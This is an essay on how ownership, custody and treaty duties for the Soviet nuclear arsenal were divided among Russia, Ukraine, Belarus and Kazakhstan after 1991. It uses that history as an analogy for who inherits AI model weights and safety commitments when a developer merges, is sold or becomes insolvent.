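# Who Inherits Model Weights and Safety Commitments When an AI Developer Ends: Lessons from the Division of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal

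## What has to be passed on when a state or a company ends

State succession is the part of international law that deals with a state's property, debts and treaties when another state takes over its territory. A separate body of law applies when a company merges, changes owners or fails. The two fields rarely meet, but the same problem arises in both when a state or company that ends was holding something dangerous and had made promises about it. Someone has to guard it, someone will be able to use it, and someone ought to keep the promises, but these may be different parties.

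The break-up of the Soviet Union is the largest example. In December 1991, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, a single nuclear arsenal was left on the territory of four sovereign states: Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine. The Soviet government had also signed treaties about those weapons and no longer existed to honour them. The new states agreed at Alma-Ata that month to keep the arsenal under one command, but it took several more years to settle who owned the weapons and who owed what to the rest of the world.

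Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are in a partly similar position. (Some laws define the term more narrowly.) They hold models that could do serious damage in the wrong hands, they have made promises about those models, and any of them could merge, split up or run out of money.

### Model weights, safety commitments and the ways a developer can end

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, with or without the developer's consent. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so two parties can each end up with the whole model.

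Frozen weights are weights that a developer keeps in storage but not in service, because it has retired the model, paused it or never released it. Anyone who loads the file onto suitable hardware gets a model with the same abilities it had when it was archived. Frozen weights are also easy to overlook when a company changes owners, since no customers use them and they earn no revenue.

A safety commitment is a developer's promise about how it will test, secure, release or withhold its models. The promise may be voluntary, part of a contract or required by law. Many developers collect their main commitments in a safety framework, a published document that sets out risk thresholds and the safeguards the developer will apply at each. Some commitments concern a particular model, such as a promise not to release it before certain tests. Others concern the company's general conduct, such as a promise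 to let outside experts examine each new model. When a developer ends, a promise about a particular model can in principle be passed on with that model's weights, but a promise about general conduct isn't tied to any asset that a successor would take over.

A developer can end or change hands in at least six ways.

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| Merger | Two companies combine, and at least one of them stops existing as a separate company. |
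| Sale of shares | New owners buy the company, which carries on under them. |
| Sale of assets | The company sells particular things, such as weights, data or computers, and keeps the rest. |
| Licence-and-hire deal | A larger company licenses the developer's technology and hires most of its staff without buying the company. |
| Split | One company divides its business among two or more. |
| Insolvency | The company cannot pay its debts, and its property goes towards paying creditors or to a rescuer. |

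Company, contract and insolvency law determine the legal effect of each event on a developer's promises. Only some of these events end the company. After a licence-and-hire deal, the original developer may survive with its name and commitments but hardly any staff.

### Ownership, custody, operational control and duties to outsiders

In ordinary speech, people tend to conflate ownership, custody and operational control of a dangerous thing. Ownership is the legal right to it. Custody is physical possession and guarding. Operational control is the practical ability to use it, such as by launching a warhead or running a model's weights.

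Nuclear-armed governments deliberately separate these relations. In a US Department of Defense manual (2000), custody includes responsibility for controlling, moving and transferring nuclear weapons, for access to them, and for keeping account of them. This is broader than mere possession but does not include authority to fire. According to the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, a US weapon spends most of its life in military custody, while another agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, designs, produces and disassembles it. Within NATO, American units keep custody of weapons that allied forces would deliver, and hand them over only on a valid order.

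The Soviet collapse separated the same relations without anyone having planned it. Missiles and bombers were in Ukraine, with some 30,000 troops attached to the missiles alone. Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017) report in *Interpreting the Bomb* that launch authority lay with the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and with Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the new Commonwealth of Independent States. Ukraine's leaders still came to claim ownership of the weapons. In *Looking Back*, Budjeryn describes this "nuclear ownership" as legal possession without operational control, a status for which the existing treaties had no name.

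Ownership, custody and operational control of model weights can be divided in a similar way. A developer may own the weights but store them on a cloud company's servers. If the developer has encrypted the file and keeps the key, the cloud company has custody but cannot run the model. An employee who leaves with both the file and the key has operational control but does not own the weights. A buyer in an asset sale could therefore acquire good title to the weights without knowing how many people can run them.

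Duties owed to outsiders are separate from all three relations. The Soviet Union owed its arms-control duties to other governments, and a developer may owe its commitments to a regulator, a customer or, more loosely, the public. These duties are not part of the warhead or the file. If one heir gets the weapon and another gets the promise, the heir with the weapon can use it without breaking any promise of its own, and the other is left with a promise it can no longer keep.

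### Successor and continuator

International lawyers first ask whether the old state has ended. State succession happens only when responsibility for territory passes from one state to another, as Zimmermann and Devaney (2019) explain in *State Succession in Treaties*. Revolutions, coups, military occupations and the collapse of effective government do not count. The state remains the same legal person through all of these and keeps its existing obligations.

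When a state loses territory or breaks up, each resulting state is either a successor or a continuator. A successor is a new legal person that takes over some or all of the old state's rights and duties. A continuator is the same legal person as the old state, with less territory. It keeps its treaties automatically, except those tied to territory it has lost, and it keeps its seat in international organisations. Successors normally have to apply for membership.

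Most governments and the International Court of Justice treated Russia as the continuator of the Soviet Union, even though the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus had declared on 8 December 1991 that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, which suggests that no state continued it. The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, made up of Serbia and Montenegro, claimed to be the continuator of the old Yugoslavia after it broke up. The United Nations did not accept the claim, and the country eventually had to apply as a new member. Having the largest share of the old state's territory and population helps such a claim, but the two cases suggest that it also needs the agreement of other states.

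Lawyers long disagreed over which of two general principles applies to states that are not continuators. Under the "clean slate" principle, a new state starts with only the treaty obligations it chooses to accept, because it never consented to the old ones. Under universal succession, the old state's treaties automatically bind every heir, because the other parties should not lose their rights through a break-up they did not cause. Zimmermann and Devaney find neither principle workable across the range of real cases. They describe state practice as mostly pragmatic solutions to individual cases, and find that very few rules have undoubtedly become customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally.

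Under one of the better-settled rules, a treaty that attaches to a piece of land binds whichever state takes over that land, even where the new state would otherwise be free of the previous state's treaties. Such treaties include those that fix a border or restrict how a state may use a territory.

### The two Vienna Conventions

Governments tried twice to write general rules for state succession. The *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties* (1978) covers treaties, and the *1983 Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of State Property* covers property, archives and debts.

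The 1978 convention applies the two rival principles to different states. Former colonies get the clean slate under Article 16. They need not keep any treaty, though they may join many by giving notice. Under Article 34, when part of a state separates or the whole state breaks up, treaties in force for the entire territory continue to bind each new state, unless the states concerned agree otherwise or continuation would defeat the treaty's purpose or radically change the conditions for its operation.

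Under Articles 8 and 9, an agreement between an old state and its heir that the heir will take over the old state's treaties is not enough by itself to create rights and duties towards the other parties to those treaties. Nor is an announcement by the heir that it has taken them over.

The default rules for a state that dissolves, taking both conventions together, are as follows.

| What the old state leaves | Who takes it, unless the successors agree otherwise |
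|---|---|
| Treaties in force for its whole territory | Each successor |
| Land, buildings and other immovable property on its territory | The successor on whose territory the property stands |
| Movable property connected with its activity in a particular territory | The successor in that territory |
| Other movable property | All successors, in equitable proportions |
| Archives needed to administer a territory, or directly about it | The successor in that territory, with copies for other successors whose territory they concern |
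| Debts | All successors, in equitable proportions that take account of the property each receives |

These rules suit railways and embassies better than nuclear weapons. A missile silo is immovable and would go to the state where it stands. Warheads are movable, and because they served the defence of the whole Union rather than of one republic, on a natural reading they would be divided in "equitable proportions". Applied literally, that would have given several states a share of the arsenal. The convention's rules on debt do not cover promises, because Article 33 limits debt to financial obligations. Article 13 requires the predecessor state to protect property from damage during the handover, but in a dissolution that state no longer exists.

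Neither convention was in force in December 1991. Each needed the consent of fifteen states. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists nine consents to the 1978 convention by the end of 1991 in its entry *Vienna Convention on succession of States in respect of treaties*. Estonia had consented, but the Soviet Union, Russia and the United States had not even signed. Ukraine joined in October 1992. North Macedonia became the fifteenth state to consent in October 1996, and the convention took effect on 6 November. It applies only to successions after that date unless the states involved agree otherwise, as the Czech Republic and Slovakia did for their separation.

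The 1983 convention drew less support. According to the dates in the International Trade Centre's *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of State Property*, Estonia was the only state that had joined by the end of 1991, and Ukraine joined in January 1993. The Centre for International Law's current entry for the convention lists seven parties as of March 2026, and the convention is still not in force.

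In *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of State Property*, a 2009 note for the United Nations, Aust, a former British government legal adviser, attributes much of the convention's failure to the drafters' reliance on equity. States had to agree on who got what, and "equitable proportions" gave them no precise guidance. Yugoslavia's successors settled most of their property questions by what Aust calls "old-fashioned horse-trading". They also had trouble with the definition of state property, which depends on what the old state owned under its own law. Yugoslavia's constitution had placed property in "social ownership", so strictly speaking much of it did not belong to the state. Equity worked better for Czechoslovakia, whose two successors divided their assets roughly two to one, in line with population.

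A convention that is not in force can still be evidence of customary law. Zimmermann and Devaney think the evidence that Article 34 reflects custom is fairly good where a state dissolves completely, but too uneven to establish a customary rule where parts of a state separate and the rest continues. Other governments treated Russia as the continuation of the Soviet Union, which made Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan separating states and weakened the argument that they had automatically inherited Soviet treaty duties.

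### What START and the NPT required

Two treaties mattered most for the weapons. One was START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 31 July 1991. According to the State Department's text, each side had seven years from the treaty's entry into force to reduce its arsenal to no more than 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991)* estimates that this meant cutting Soviet long-range warheads by a quarter and American ones by 15 per cent. The two sides also had to exchange data on their forces and admit each other's inspectors at short notice, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

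The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty has no category for a state with weapons on its soil that it cannot fire. American officials later took the view that the mere presence of such weapons did not amount to owning or controlling them, so a host state could still join as a non-nuclear member (*Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol to the START Treaty*, Federation of American Scientists copy).

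Even if the 1978 convention had been in force, it would have been a poor guide to START or the NPT. Article 34 continues only treaties already in force, and START did not enter into force until December 1994. In a break-up, the convention's rules for treaties signed but not yet ratified cover only multilateral treaties, and START was bilateral. Article 34 would have applied to the NPT, which was in force, but it was unclear what each successor would inherit. If each had inherited the Soviet Union's status as a nuclear-weapon state, the treaty would have gained three more such states. That would have been so contrary to the treaty's purpose that the exception to Article 34 would presumably have ruled it out.

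Treating Russia as the Soviet Union's continuator meant that Russia alone took the Soviet place among the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. This helped less with START, because Russia could take over the Soviet Union's obligations but had no authority of its own to destroy a silo in Kazakhstan or admit American inspectors to a missile base in Ukraine.

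## How the Soviet arsenal was placed under one command in December 1991

The leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed two agreements nine days apart, which dealt mainly with who could order a launch and which weapons would be removed first. They left ownership and treaty duties for later.

### Where the weapons were

In the autumn of 1991 the Soviet Union had about 27,000 active nuclear weapons, some 15,000 of them tactical, according to *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. All such totals are estimates, because the exact number was secret. Strategic weapons are the long-range missiles and bomber weapons that could reach the United States. Tactical weapons have a shorter range and include artillery shells, mines, torpedoes and anti-aircraft missiles.

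Tactical weapons had apparently been present in all fifteen Soviet republics. The armed forces had probably removed them from Armenia and Azerbaijan before the attempted coup of August 1991, because of the fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, and from the three Baltic states soon after it. That left ten republics with nuclear weapons on their territory, though this account is uncertain. In November 1991 an Estonian newspaper carried a claim that the airfield at Tartu held close to 300 nuclear warheads and bombs, which Soviet commanders denied. The article is translated in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1992), a bulletin from a US government translation service.

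Strategic weapons were in only four republics. The best-documented figures are for September 1990 and come from data the Soviet government supplied for START.

| Republic | Strategic warheads under START's counting rules | Main strategic weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 7,327 | Land-based missiles, missile submarines, bombers |
| Ukraine | 1,568 | SS-19 and SS-24 missiles, bombers |
| Kazakhstan | 1,360 | SS-18 missiles, bombers |
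| Belarus | 54 | SS-25 missiles on road vehicles |

Other sources give higher totals, mainly because START counted fewer weapons on each bomber than it could carry. In Kazakhstan, for example, 104 SS-18 missiles carried ten warheads each, or 1,040 in all. That leaves 320 of the treaty total for the country's 40 bombers, or eight each, but De Andreis and Calogero estimate that the bombers had about 370. The gap was wider in Ukraine. Its 176 missiles could carry 1,240 warheads, and the bombers there in late 1994 could carry another 494, for a total of 1,734. The Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* puts the Ukrainian total at 1,900.

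Soviet forces also kept deploying weapons after September 1990. Belarus received another 27 single-warhead missiles after START was signed, bringing its total to 81, and Ukraine received six more heavy bombers in the second half of 1991. By any of these counts, Ukraine and Kazakhstan each had more warheads on their soil than Britain, France and China combined.

### What the republics' leaders wanted

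The leaders of the republics had asked for different arrangements during the autumn. Leonid Kravchuk, who became Ukraine's president in December, told the newspaper *Izvestiya* in November that Ukraine did not need "the nuclear button" and favoured a unified collective command. On 2 December, the day after Ukrainians voted for independence, he proposed that the four republics form a joint body to control all the weapons until Ukraine's were destroyed.

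Nursultan Nazarbayev, Kazakhstan's president, was less willing to give up the weapons. He said in September that Kazakhstan would not renounce the weapons on its territory, that no single state should control them, and that Russia and Kazakhstan should decide together on their use (Skootsky, 1995, *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994*).

Western governments wanted only one nuclear-armed state to emerge, with the whole arsenal under central control. James Baker, the US secretary of state, visited all four republics between 15 and 20 December to press the point. In the 8 December agreement that founded the Commonwealth of Independent States, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus had already promised to keep nuclear weapons under joint control, but they left the procedure to a special agreement.

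### The Alma-Ata agreement of 21 December

The four states signed that agreement in Alma-Ata, Kazakhstan, on 21 December. The English text is in the Council of Europe's *Agreements establishing the Commonwealth of Independent States* (1994). That day, the leaders of all eleven members of the new Commonwealth also gave Marshal Shaposhnikov temporary command of the armed forces and endorsed Russia's claim to the Soviet seat at the United Nations. They jointly guaranteed the Soviet Union's treaty obligations without dividing them up.

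Under Article 1 of the nuclear agreement, the nuclear weapons of the joint strategic forces protect every member of the Commonwealth, including those with none on their soil. In Article 2, the four states confirm the Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Russia dropped that promise in a new military doctrine in November 1993. Article 3 commits the four states to develop nuclear policy jointly.

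Article 4 gives Russia's president the decision to use the weapons until Belarus and Ukraine are free of nuclear weapons. He must make that decision "with the consent of" the heads of the other signatory states, under procedures that all four states draw up together.

Translations of the key phrase differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Won't Launch 1st Strike, 4 States Pledge* translated it at the time as "after consulting", which would have given the other three leaders a right to be heard but not a veto. The Russian text, the Commonwealth of Independent States' *О совместных мерах в отношении ядерного оружия* (1991), has *po soglasovaniyu s*, which officials use when one body needs another's approval. "Consent" is therefore the better translation, and on paper each of the other three presidents could refuse.

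Article 5 has three parts. In the first, Belarus and Ukraine commit to joining the NPT as non-nuclear states and to accepting inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the second, all four states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. The third allows weapons to be moved from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to Russia "for the purpose of their destruction", which the ban would otherwise have prevented. This exception does not cover weapons that Russia meant to keep in service, but Russia later added mobile missiles from Belarus and bombers from Kazakhstan to its own forces.

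Under Article 6, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had until 1 July 1992 to send their tactical weapons to central bases next to the manufacturing plants, where workers would dismantle them "under joint control". In Article 7, all four governments promised to submit START to their parliaments.

Article 4 mentions the elimination of weapons in Belarus and Ukraine but not in Kazakhstan, and only Belarus and Ukraine promise to join the NPT. Kazakhstan's only disarmament deadline was for tactical weapons. As a signatory, however, it had a say in any decision by Russia's president to use nuclear weapons.

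Nazarbayev told reporters in Alma-Ata that "the question of our strategic weapons will be settled by a separate agreement." A few days earlier, during Baker's visit, he had said publicly that Kazakhstan would not give up all its strategic arms while Russia had any. According to Baker, Nazarbayev had said in private that Kazakhstan would join the NPT as a non-nuclear state once other countries recognised its independence. The two positions are hard to reconcile, and the omission from the agreement let Nazarbayev avoid choosing between them.

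Under Article 8, the agreement would enter into force thirty days after all the signatories had deposited their ratifications with the Russian government. *Denuklearyzacja Ukrainy*, a legal study by Czachor (2025), reports that Ukraine's parliament ratified only the founding agreement of 8 December and concludes that the Alma-Ata agreement did not bind Ukraine. Because Article 8 required every signatory's ratification, Ukraine's omission also kept the agreement from ever taking effect for the other three.

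The four governments still carried out much of the agreement. Western states had made such pledges a condition of recognising the new countries, and the United States recognised Ukraine on 25 December, four days after the signing. Russia also had little need for a binding treaty to keep control of launches, because the equipment for ordering a launch was already in Moscow.

### The Minsk agreement of 30 December

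Nine days later, all eleven Commonwealth members signed a second agreement, in Minsk, on strategic forces in general. It took effect on signature, without the ratification that the Alma-Ata agreement required.

The rule on use was now broader. Until all nuclear weapons were eliminated, Russia's president would decide on their use "in agreement with" the heads of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had strategic weapons on their soil, and "in consultation with" the heads of the other seven members. Kazakhstan now had the same standing as Ukraine and Belarus.

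Ukraine also accepted deadlines that no other state did. Its weapons came under a Combined Strategic Forces Command, with the aim of preventing their use and dismantling them all by the end of 1994. The tactical weapons were to be removed by 1 July 1992, the date also set at Alma-Ata. Once all strategic forces or nuclear weapons had left a state's territory, the agreement would cease to apply to that state, and it would lose its say over launches.

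De Andreis and Calogero doubt that the veto would have had much effect in a crisis. They expect consultation would have worked as in NATO, "time and circumstances permitting", and only for weapons outside Russia. Engineers did install a special communications network linking the presidential offices in Kiev, Minsk and Alma-Ata to Yeltsin's. The three presidents also asked for a "key", a technical means of blocking a launch from their territory, but did not get one.

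### How a launch order reached a missile

Specialists distinguish negative control, which prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authority, from positive control, which ensures that the weapon works when the proper authority orders its use. The Soviet system favoured negative control. De Andreis and Calogero, who rely largely on the American specialist Bruce Blair, describe the chain for a land-based missile roughly as follows.

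1. The president, the defence minister and the Chief of the General Staff each had a briefcase for sending codes. The president and the defence minister sent theirs over a dedicated channel.
2. An electronic device checked the two codes and combined them. A second device added the code from the Chief of the General Staff.
3. The resulting permission code went to the commanders of the forces that would carry out the launch. Together with the General Staff, they issued a direct command to the launch crews.
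4. Each crew received a preliminary command, followed by further codes that physically unblocked its missiles. If the crew failed to enter them correctly in three tries, the system locked it out.
5. After lift-off, a sensor had to register the acceleration of a real launch before the warhead could arm itself.

The permission code in the third step showed that the order was genuine. To fire, the crew also needed the unblocking codes in the fourth step, which it did not normally have. Americans call locks that require such codes permissive action links. De Andreis and Calogero believe that the Soviet locks covered every category of strategic weapon, including submarine missiles, which had no such locks on American submarines.

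Other safeguards made it even harder for a rogue unit to act alone. Launching a land-based missile took at least three people. Any unauthorised attempt sent an automatic report to a central command post near Moscow, which could deactivate the missiles. The top leadership could also bypass the crews and launch land-based missiles directly.

The engineers had designed all this for a single state with a known leadership, and in late 1991 it was not always clear who had the briefcases. De Andreis and Calogero think the Chief of the General Staff may have had access to all three for a day or two during the August coup. In a German television interview broadcast on 20 November, Yeltsin assured viewers that no one could press the button without both the Soviet president and the defence minister. Six days later the Moscow newspaper *Nezavisimaya Gazeta*, citing Yeltsin's own associates, reported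 that Shaposhnikov, the defence minister, had no access to a briefcase.

The new Commonwealth did not immediately clear this up. For a time in 1992, the commander of its joint armed forces and the commander of its strategic forces each had a briefcase. De Andreis and Calogero could not establish whether these two officers, both Russian, answered to Yeltsin or to the Commonwealth's council of heads of state.

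### Blocking a launch and ordering one

None of these arrangements allowed the president of Ukraine, Belarus or Kazakhstan to order a launch. De Andreis and Calogero point out that a host state could always block one by crude means, such as parking a truck on the roof of a missile silo. A crew loyal to the host government could also refuse to carry out an order, but this was a less certain obstacle because Moscow could launch missiles directly. By early 1993, Ukraine was paying, housing and supplying the missile troops on its soil, while Moscow kept the means of launch. "No one fully controls the weapons in Ukraine today," a Ukrainian official named Kostenko told the Los Angeles Times (1993). Kostenko added that Russia could fire the missiles but could not take them away without using force.

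How quickly Ukraine could have moved from blocking launches to ordering them was guesswork. De Andreis and Calogero give no estimate in months, but they judge that Russia was the only plausible successor to the Soviet command system in the short term, with Ukraine second in line "but only over the longer term". The technical details they give suggest reasons for this ranking.

Ukraine had a factory that had made the locks for ballistic missiles and a military school in Kharkov that had trained launch officers, but both of its missile types had drawbacks. Ukrainian industry had built the SS-24 and could probably maintain it, but the missile's blocking devices and targeting programs were Russian. The SS-24 also could not hit anything closer than about 2,000 kilometres, which made it a poor deterrent against Russia, whose main cities were mostly nearer. The SS-19 could fly shorter distances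 and had largely Ukrainian blocking devices, but it came from Russia and used a toxic, volatile liquid fuel, and Ukraine could not properly maintain it.

Even with the locks open, Ukraine probably could not have aimed either missile at new targets, because it had no access to the necessary satellite measurements of the earth. The cruise missiles on its bombers had simpler locks and reportedly needed no launch codes from the national leadership, but Soviet forces had removed the missiles' targeting data and Ukraine could not replace it. Ukraine might still have turned the warheads into bombs that aircraft could drop. De Andreis and Calogero consider this a convoluted route for a country that already had most of what it needed to build such bombs from scratch.

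An independent arsenal would also have required warning radars and satellites, command posts and secure communications. In November 1991 *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* put the cost of a modern control system for one republic at 10 to 15 billion roubles, excluding running costs. The estimate appeared in an article attacking Ukrainian and Kazakh claims to the weapons, so the writer had a motive to choose a high figure. Still, the list of missing equipment supports the point that Ukraine needed far more than the missiles themselves.

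### The withdrawal of the tactical weapons

Tactical weapons were more urgent because they were small and scattered, and some were poorly locked. A Russian specialist cited by De Andreis and Calogero reported that old tactical warheads had unreliable mechanical locks or none at all. Someone with custody of one of these weapons was much closer to being able to use it than someone with custody of a strategic missile.

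The withdrawal had begun before the Soviet Union broke up. On 27 September 1991 President George Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and called on the Soviet Union to respond. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, made a matching pledge on 5 October. So when the four republics set their deadline at Alma-Ata, they were taking over a plan that the Soviet armed forces had already started to carry out.

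Crews mechanically disabled each warhead before it travelled. They loaded no more than two warheads into a railway wagon and no more than one onto a truck. Armoured vehicles drove between the trucks, and aircraft flew overhead. According to General Sergei Zelentsov, who was in charge of the transfers, tactical warheads remained only in Ukraine and Belarus by the end of February 1992.

Kravchuk halted the shipments on 13 March, when about half of Ukraine's warheads had already left. He complained that Russia had not given adequate assurances that it would destroy them. Belarus's acting defence minister voiced a similar worry the next day. The Alma-Ata agreement had provided for dismantling "under joint control", but Ukraine objected that it had too little part in the process.

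After strong pressure from other governments, especially the United States, Ukraine agreed to resume the transfers. Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed a new transport agreement on 16 April, and the last tactical weapons left Ukraine on 5 May, almost two months ahead of the deadline. Skootsky puts the number removed from Ukraine at about 2,000, while De Andreis and Calogero put it at 2,000 to 3,000. De Andreis and Calogero know of no serious incident during the transfers, which brought some 6,000 warheads to Russia in under six months.

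Kravchuk had reason to worry about whether Russia would destroy the warheads. Russian depots filled up, and some warheads went into stores built for ordinary ammunition. In September 1994 a senior US defence official estimated that Russia still had between 6,000 and 13,000 non-strategic warheads. De Andreis and Calogero could not tell whether dismantling was slow or Russia had decided to keep a large stock. A decade later, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons in Russia* (2004) still gave 12,000 as a possible figure. These totals include weapons that had always been in Russia, so they do not show that Russia kept Ukraine's. But by giving up custody, the host states had lost their main means of making Russia honour the agreement.

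### The end of the joint command

The joint command lasted about eighteen months. In February 1992 the Commonwealth's members gave the strategic forces a separate command, under the commander of the joint armed forces and the council of heads of state. On 5 April Kravchuk decreed that the missile army and the air army based in Ukraine now belonged to Ukraine's armed forces and that their soldiers had to take the Ukrainian military oath. This gave Ukraine authority over the personnel but no power to launch the weapons. Czachor and the Los Angeles Times place this step in the spring of 1992, though De Andreis and Calogero put it a year later.

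Russia had lost interest in sharing command. Its partners had approved draft agreements that would have left control of nuclear weapons with the Commonwealth's main command. The Russian defence minister, Pavel Grachev, rejected them, arguing that the Commonwealth "is not a state" and so had no right to control or use such weapons. The members abolished the joint military command on 15 June 1993, when hundreds of strategic missiles were still outside Russia. The Minsk agreement had entrusted Ukraine's weapons to that command. Russia went back to the Soviet arrangement, in which the president, the defence minister and the Chief of the General Staff each held one set of codes, but all three now served Russia alone.

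## How the Lisbon Protocol of 1992 divided the Soviet Union's treaty obligations

Russia had not needed a treaty to keep control of launches, but the Soviet promise to destroy missiles under START was harder to pass on. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had signed the treaty, and by January 1992 the Soviet Union had dissolved. The Bush administration had sent START to Congress in November 1991 as an agreement with the Soviet Union, and neither side had ratified it.

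In October 1990, before the Soviet Union broke up, a Defense Department lawyer, Geoffrey Greiveldinger, studied what a breakup would mean for START. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, reports that Greiveldinger concluded the treaty's inspections would be one of the main problems, whichever rules of state succession applied.

### The proposal to make Russia the only party

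In January 1992 the Bush administration sent Reginald Bartholomew, an under secretary of state, to Moscow, Kiev, Minsk and Alma-Ata. He explained that Washington wanted START to remain a treaty between two states. On the former Soviet side, only the Russian parliament would ratify it. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan would then sign separate agreements with Russia on how to carry it out.

Under this formula the three would have been "basing countries", meaning states that host weapons covered by a treaty without being parties to it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had used the same term for the European allies that hosted American and Soviet missiles. According to the US government's analysis of the Protocol, kept online by the Federation of American Scientists, officials worried that making the three states parties to START instead could imply that they owned and controlled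 the weapons on their soil, which would have conflicted with their joining the NPT as non-nuclear states.

All three governments rejected the formula. They considered themselves as much successors of the Soviet Union as Russia was, and wanted their own parliaments to debate and ratify the treaty. Thomas Graham, a lawyer on Bartholomew's team, recalled that the Ukrainians were especially insistent. Belarusian officials, who cooperated on almost every other nuclear question, also objected to being excluded.

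At a meeting of the four foreign ministers on 11 April 1992, Andrei Kozyrev of Russia argued that START concerned Russia alone. He said it was unclear how Ukraine could be a party to a treaty about nuclear arsenals if it was going to be a nuclear-free state. Budjeryn points out that START was not strictly about nuclear arsenals, because it limited missiles, bombers and launchers and only estimated the warheads they carried. But Kozyrev had a point, because all the systems it limited were nuclear-armed, and a state that joined START as an heir to the Soviet Union might also appear to inherit its weapons.

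Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were included because Soviet missiles were on their territory. If the United States and Russia had gone ahead without them, the three governments could have refused entry to American inspectors or obstructed the removal of the weapons. The State Department therefore drafted a five-party protocol in April. The United States was also in some hurry, and *Pages 155-160 from DEFE 70-2838*, a summary of a British defence file, links the agreement to the aim of ratifying START before the US presidential election that November. Presidents Bush and Kravchuk announced on 6 May that they had reached an understanding, and representatives of all five states signed the Protocol in Lisbon on 23 May.

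### How four states became one side of the treaty

The Protocol's six articles take up less than three pages in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Lisbon Protocol*. Under Article I, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine take on the Soviet Union's START obligations as its successor states "in connection with the Treaty". The negotiators added that phrase to confine the article to START. The four governments were still discussing how to divide other Soviet rights, debts and property, and none wanted to prejudge the result. The wording also allowed Russia to be both the Soviet Union's continuator at the United Nations and one of its four successors under START.

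Article III made it unnecessary to rewrite the treaty. Wherever START mentions the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics, the reader is to understand the four states, and "national territory" means their combined territory. The US government's analysis works through some of the practical effects:

- START required the Soviet side's inspectors to be Soviet citizens. They could now be citizens of any of the four states.
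- American inspectors had to leave the inspected party's territory when the treaty told them to. They now had to leave all four countries, so they could not simply cross from Ukraine into Russia.
- The host had to give inspectors a telephone line to their embassy. For an inspection in Belarus, this now meant the American embassy in Minsk.
- English and Russian remained the only working languages, which spared the United States from finding Ukrainian, Belarusian and Kazakh speakers for its teams.

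Article II required the four states to arrange among themselves how to carry out the reductions, apply the inspection rules equally across their territories, and share costs. The division of costs between the American and Soviet sides did not change, and the United States neither had nor wanted a say in how the four states split the Soviet side's share. The Protocol contains no fallback in case they failed to agree.

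Article IV gave all four states a place on the commission that handled compliance questions, but left the form of their participation to be decided later. The five parties agreed on the commission's procedures in Geneva on 23 October 1992. The Commonwealth of Independent States, which nominally commanded the weapons at the time, was not a party to START and had no role in carrying it out.

In Article V, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to join the NPT as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time". The article sets no deadline because Ukraine argued that its government could not guarantee when an independent parliament would act. American officials took the phrase as a promise to move as fast as possible, but they had no date after which they could call Ukraine late.

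Article V also addressed the worry about the three states that had led Washington to propose treating them as basing countries. They became full parties to START and agreed in the same bargain not to be nuclear powers. The preamble supports this by recalling the Commonwealth's commitment to keep the weapons under "a single unified authority". The Alma-Ata and Minsk agreements posed another difficulty because they required Russia's president to obtain the other presidents' agreement before using the weapons. American lawyers concluded that a right to be asked did not amount to "control" under the NPT, so the three states could keep it and still join as non-nuclear members.

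Under Article VI, each of the five states had to ratify START and the Protocol together. The treaty would enter into force only when all five had exchanged ratification documents, so any one of them could hold it up for the others.

### Pooled inspection quotas

The Protocol gave the four successor states one shared set of inspection rights and duties. START allowed each side ten inspections a year to check how many warheads a missile carried. The United States could hold all ten in Russia or spread them across the four states. The four states shared ten such inspections in the United States.

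Separate quotas would have quadrupled the number of inspections on American soil or required a formula for dividing ten inspections among four countries of very different sizes. With a shared quota, the successors had to coordinate their requests, which was one of the tasks Article II left to them. According to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*, the United States conducted 335 inspections of all kinds during the treaty's first seven years. The Association attributes all 243 inspections in the other direction to Russia, although the other three states also had the right to take part.

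### The three leaders' letters

Article I of the Protocol only commits Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to meet START's limits, which would still leave thousands of warheads in service. The Protocol doesn't require the last three to give up the weapons on their territory. Their leaders wrote separate letters to President Bush promising to remove all of them.

The three governments refused to sign a protocol that required them to eliminate all their nuclear weapons while Russia kept its own, because this would look like unequal treatment. They were willing to accept the same duty in letters. The difference was small, since Article V of the protocol already treats them differently from Russia by requiring only them to join the NPT as non-nuclear states. But the letters allowed the American negotiators to obtain binding promises without an explicit disarmament clause in the protocol for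 three of the five parties.

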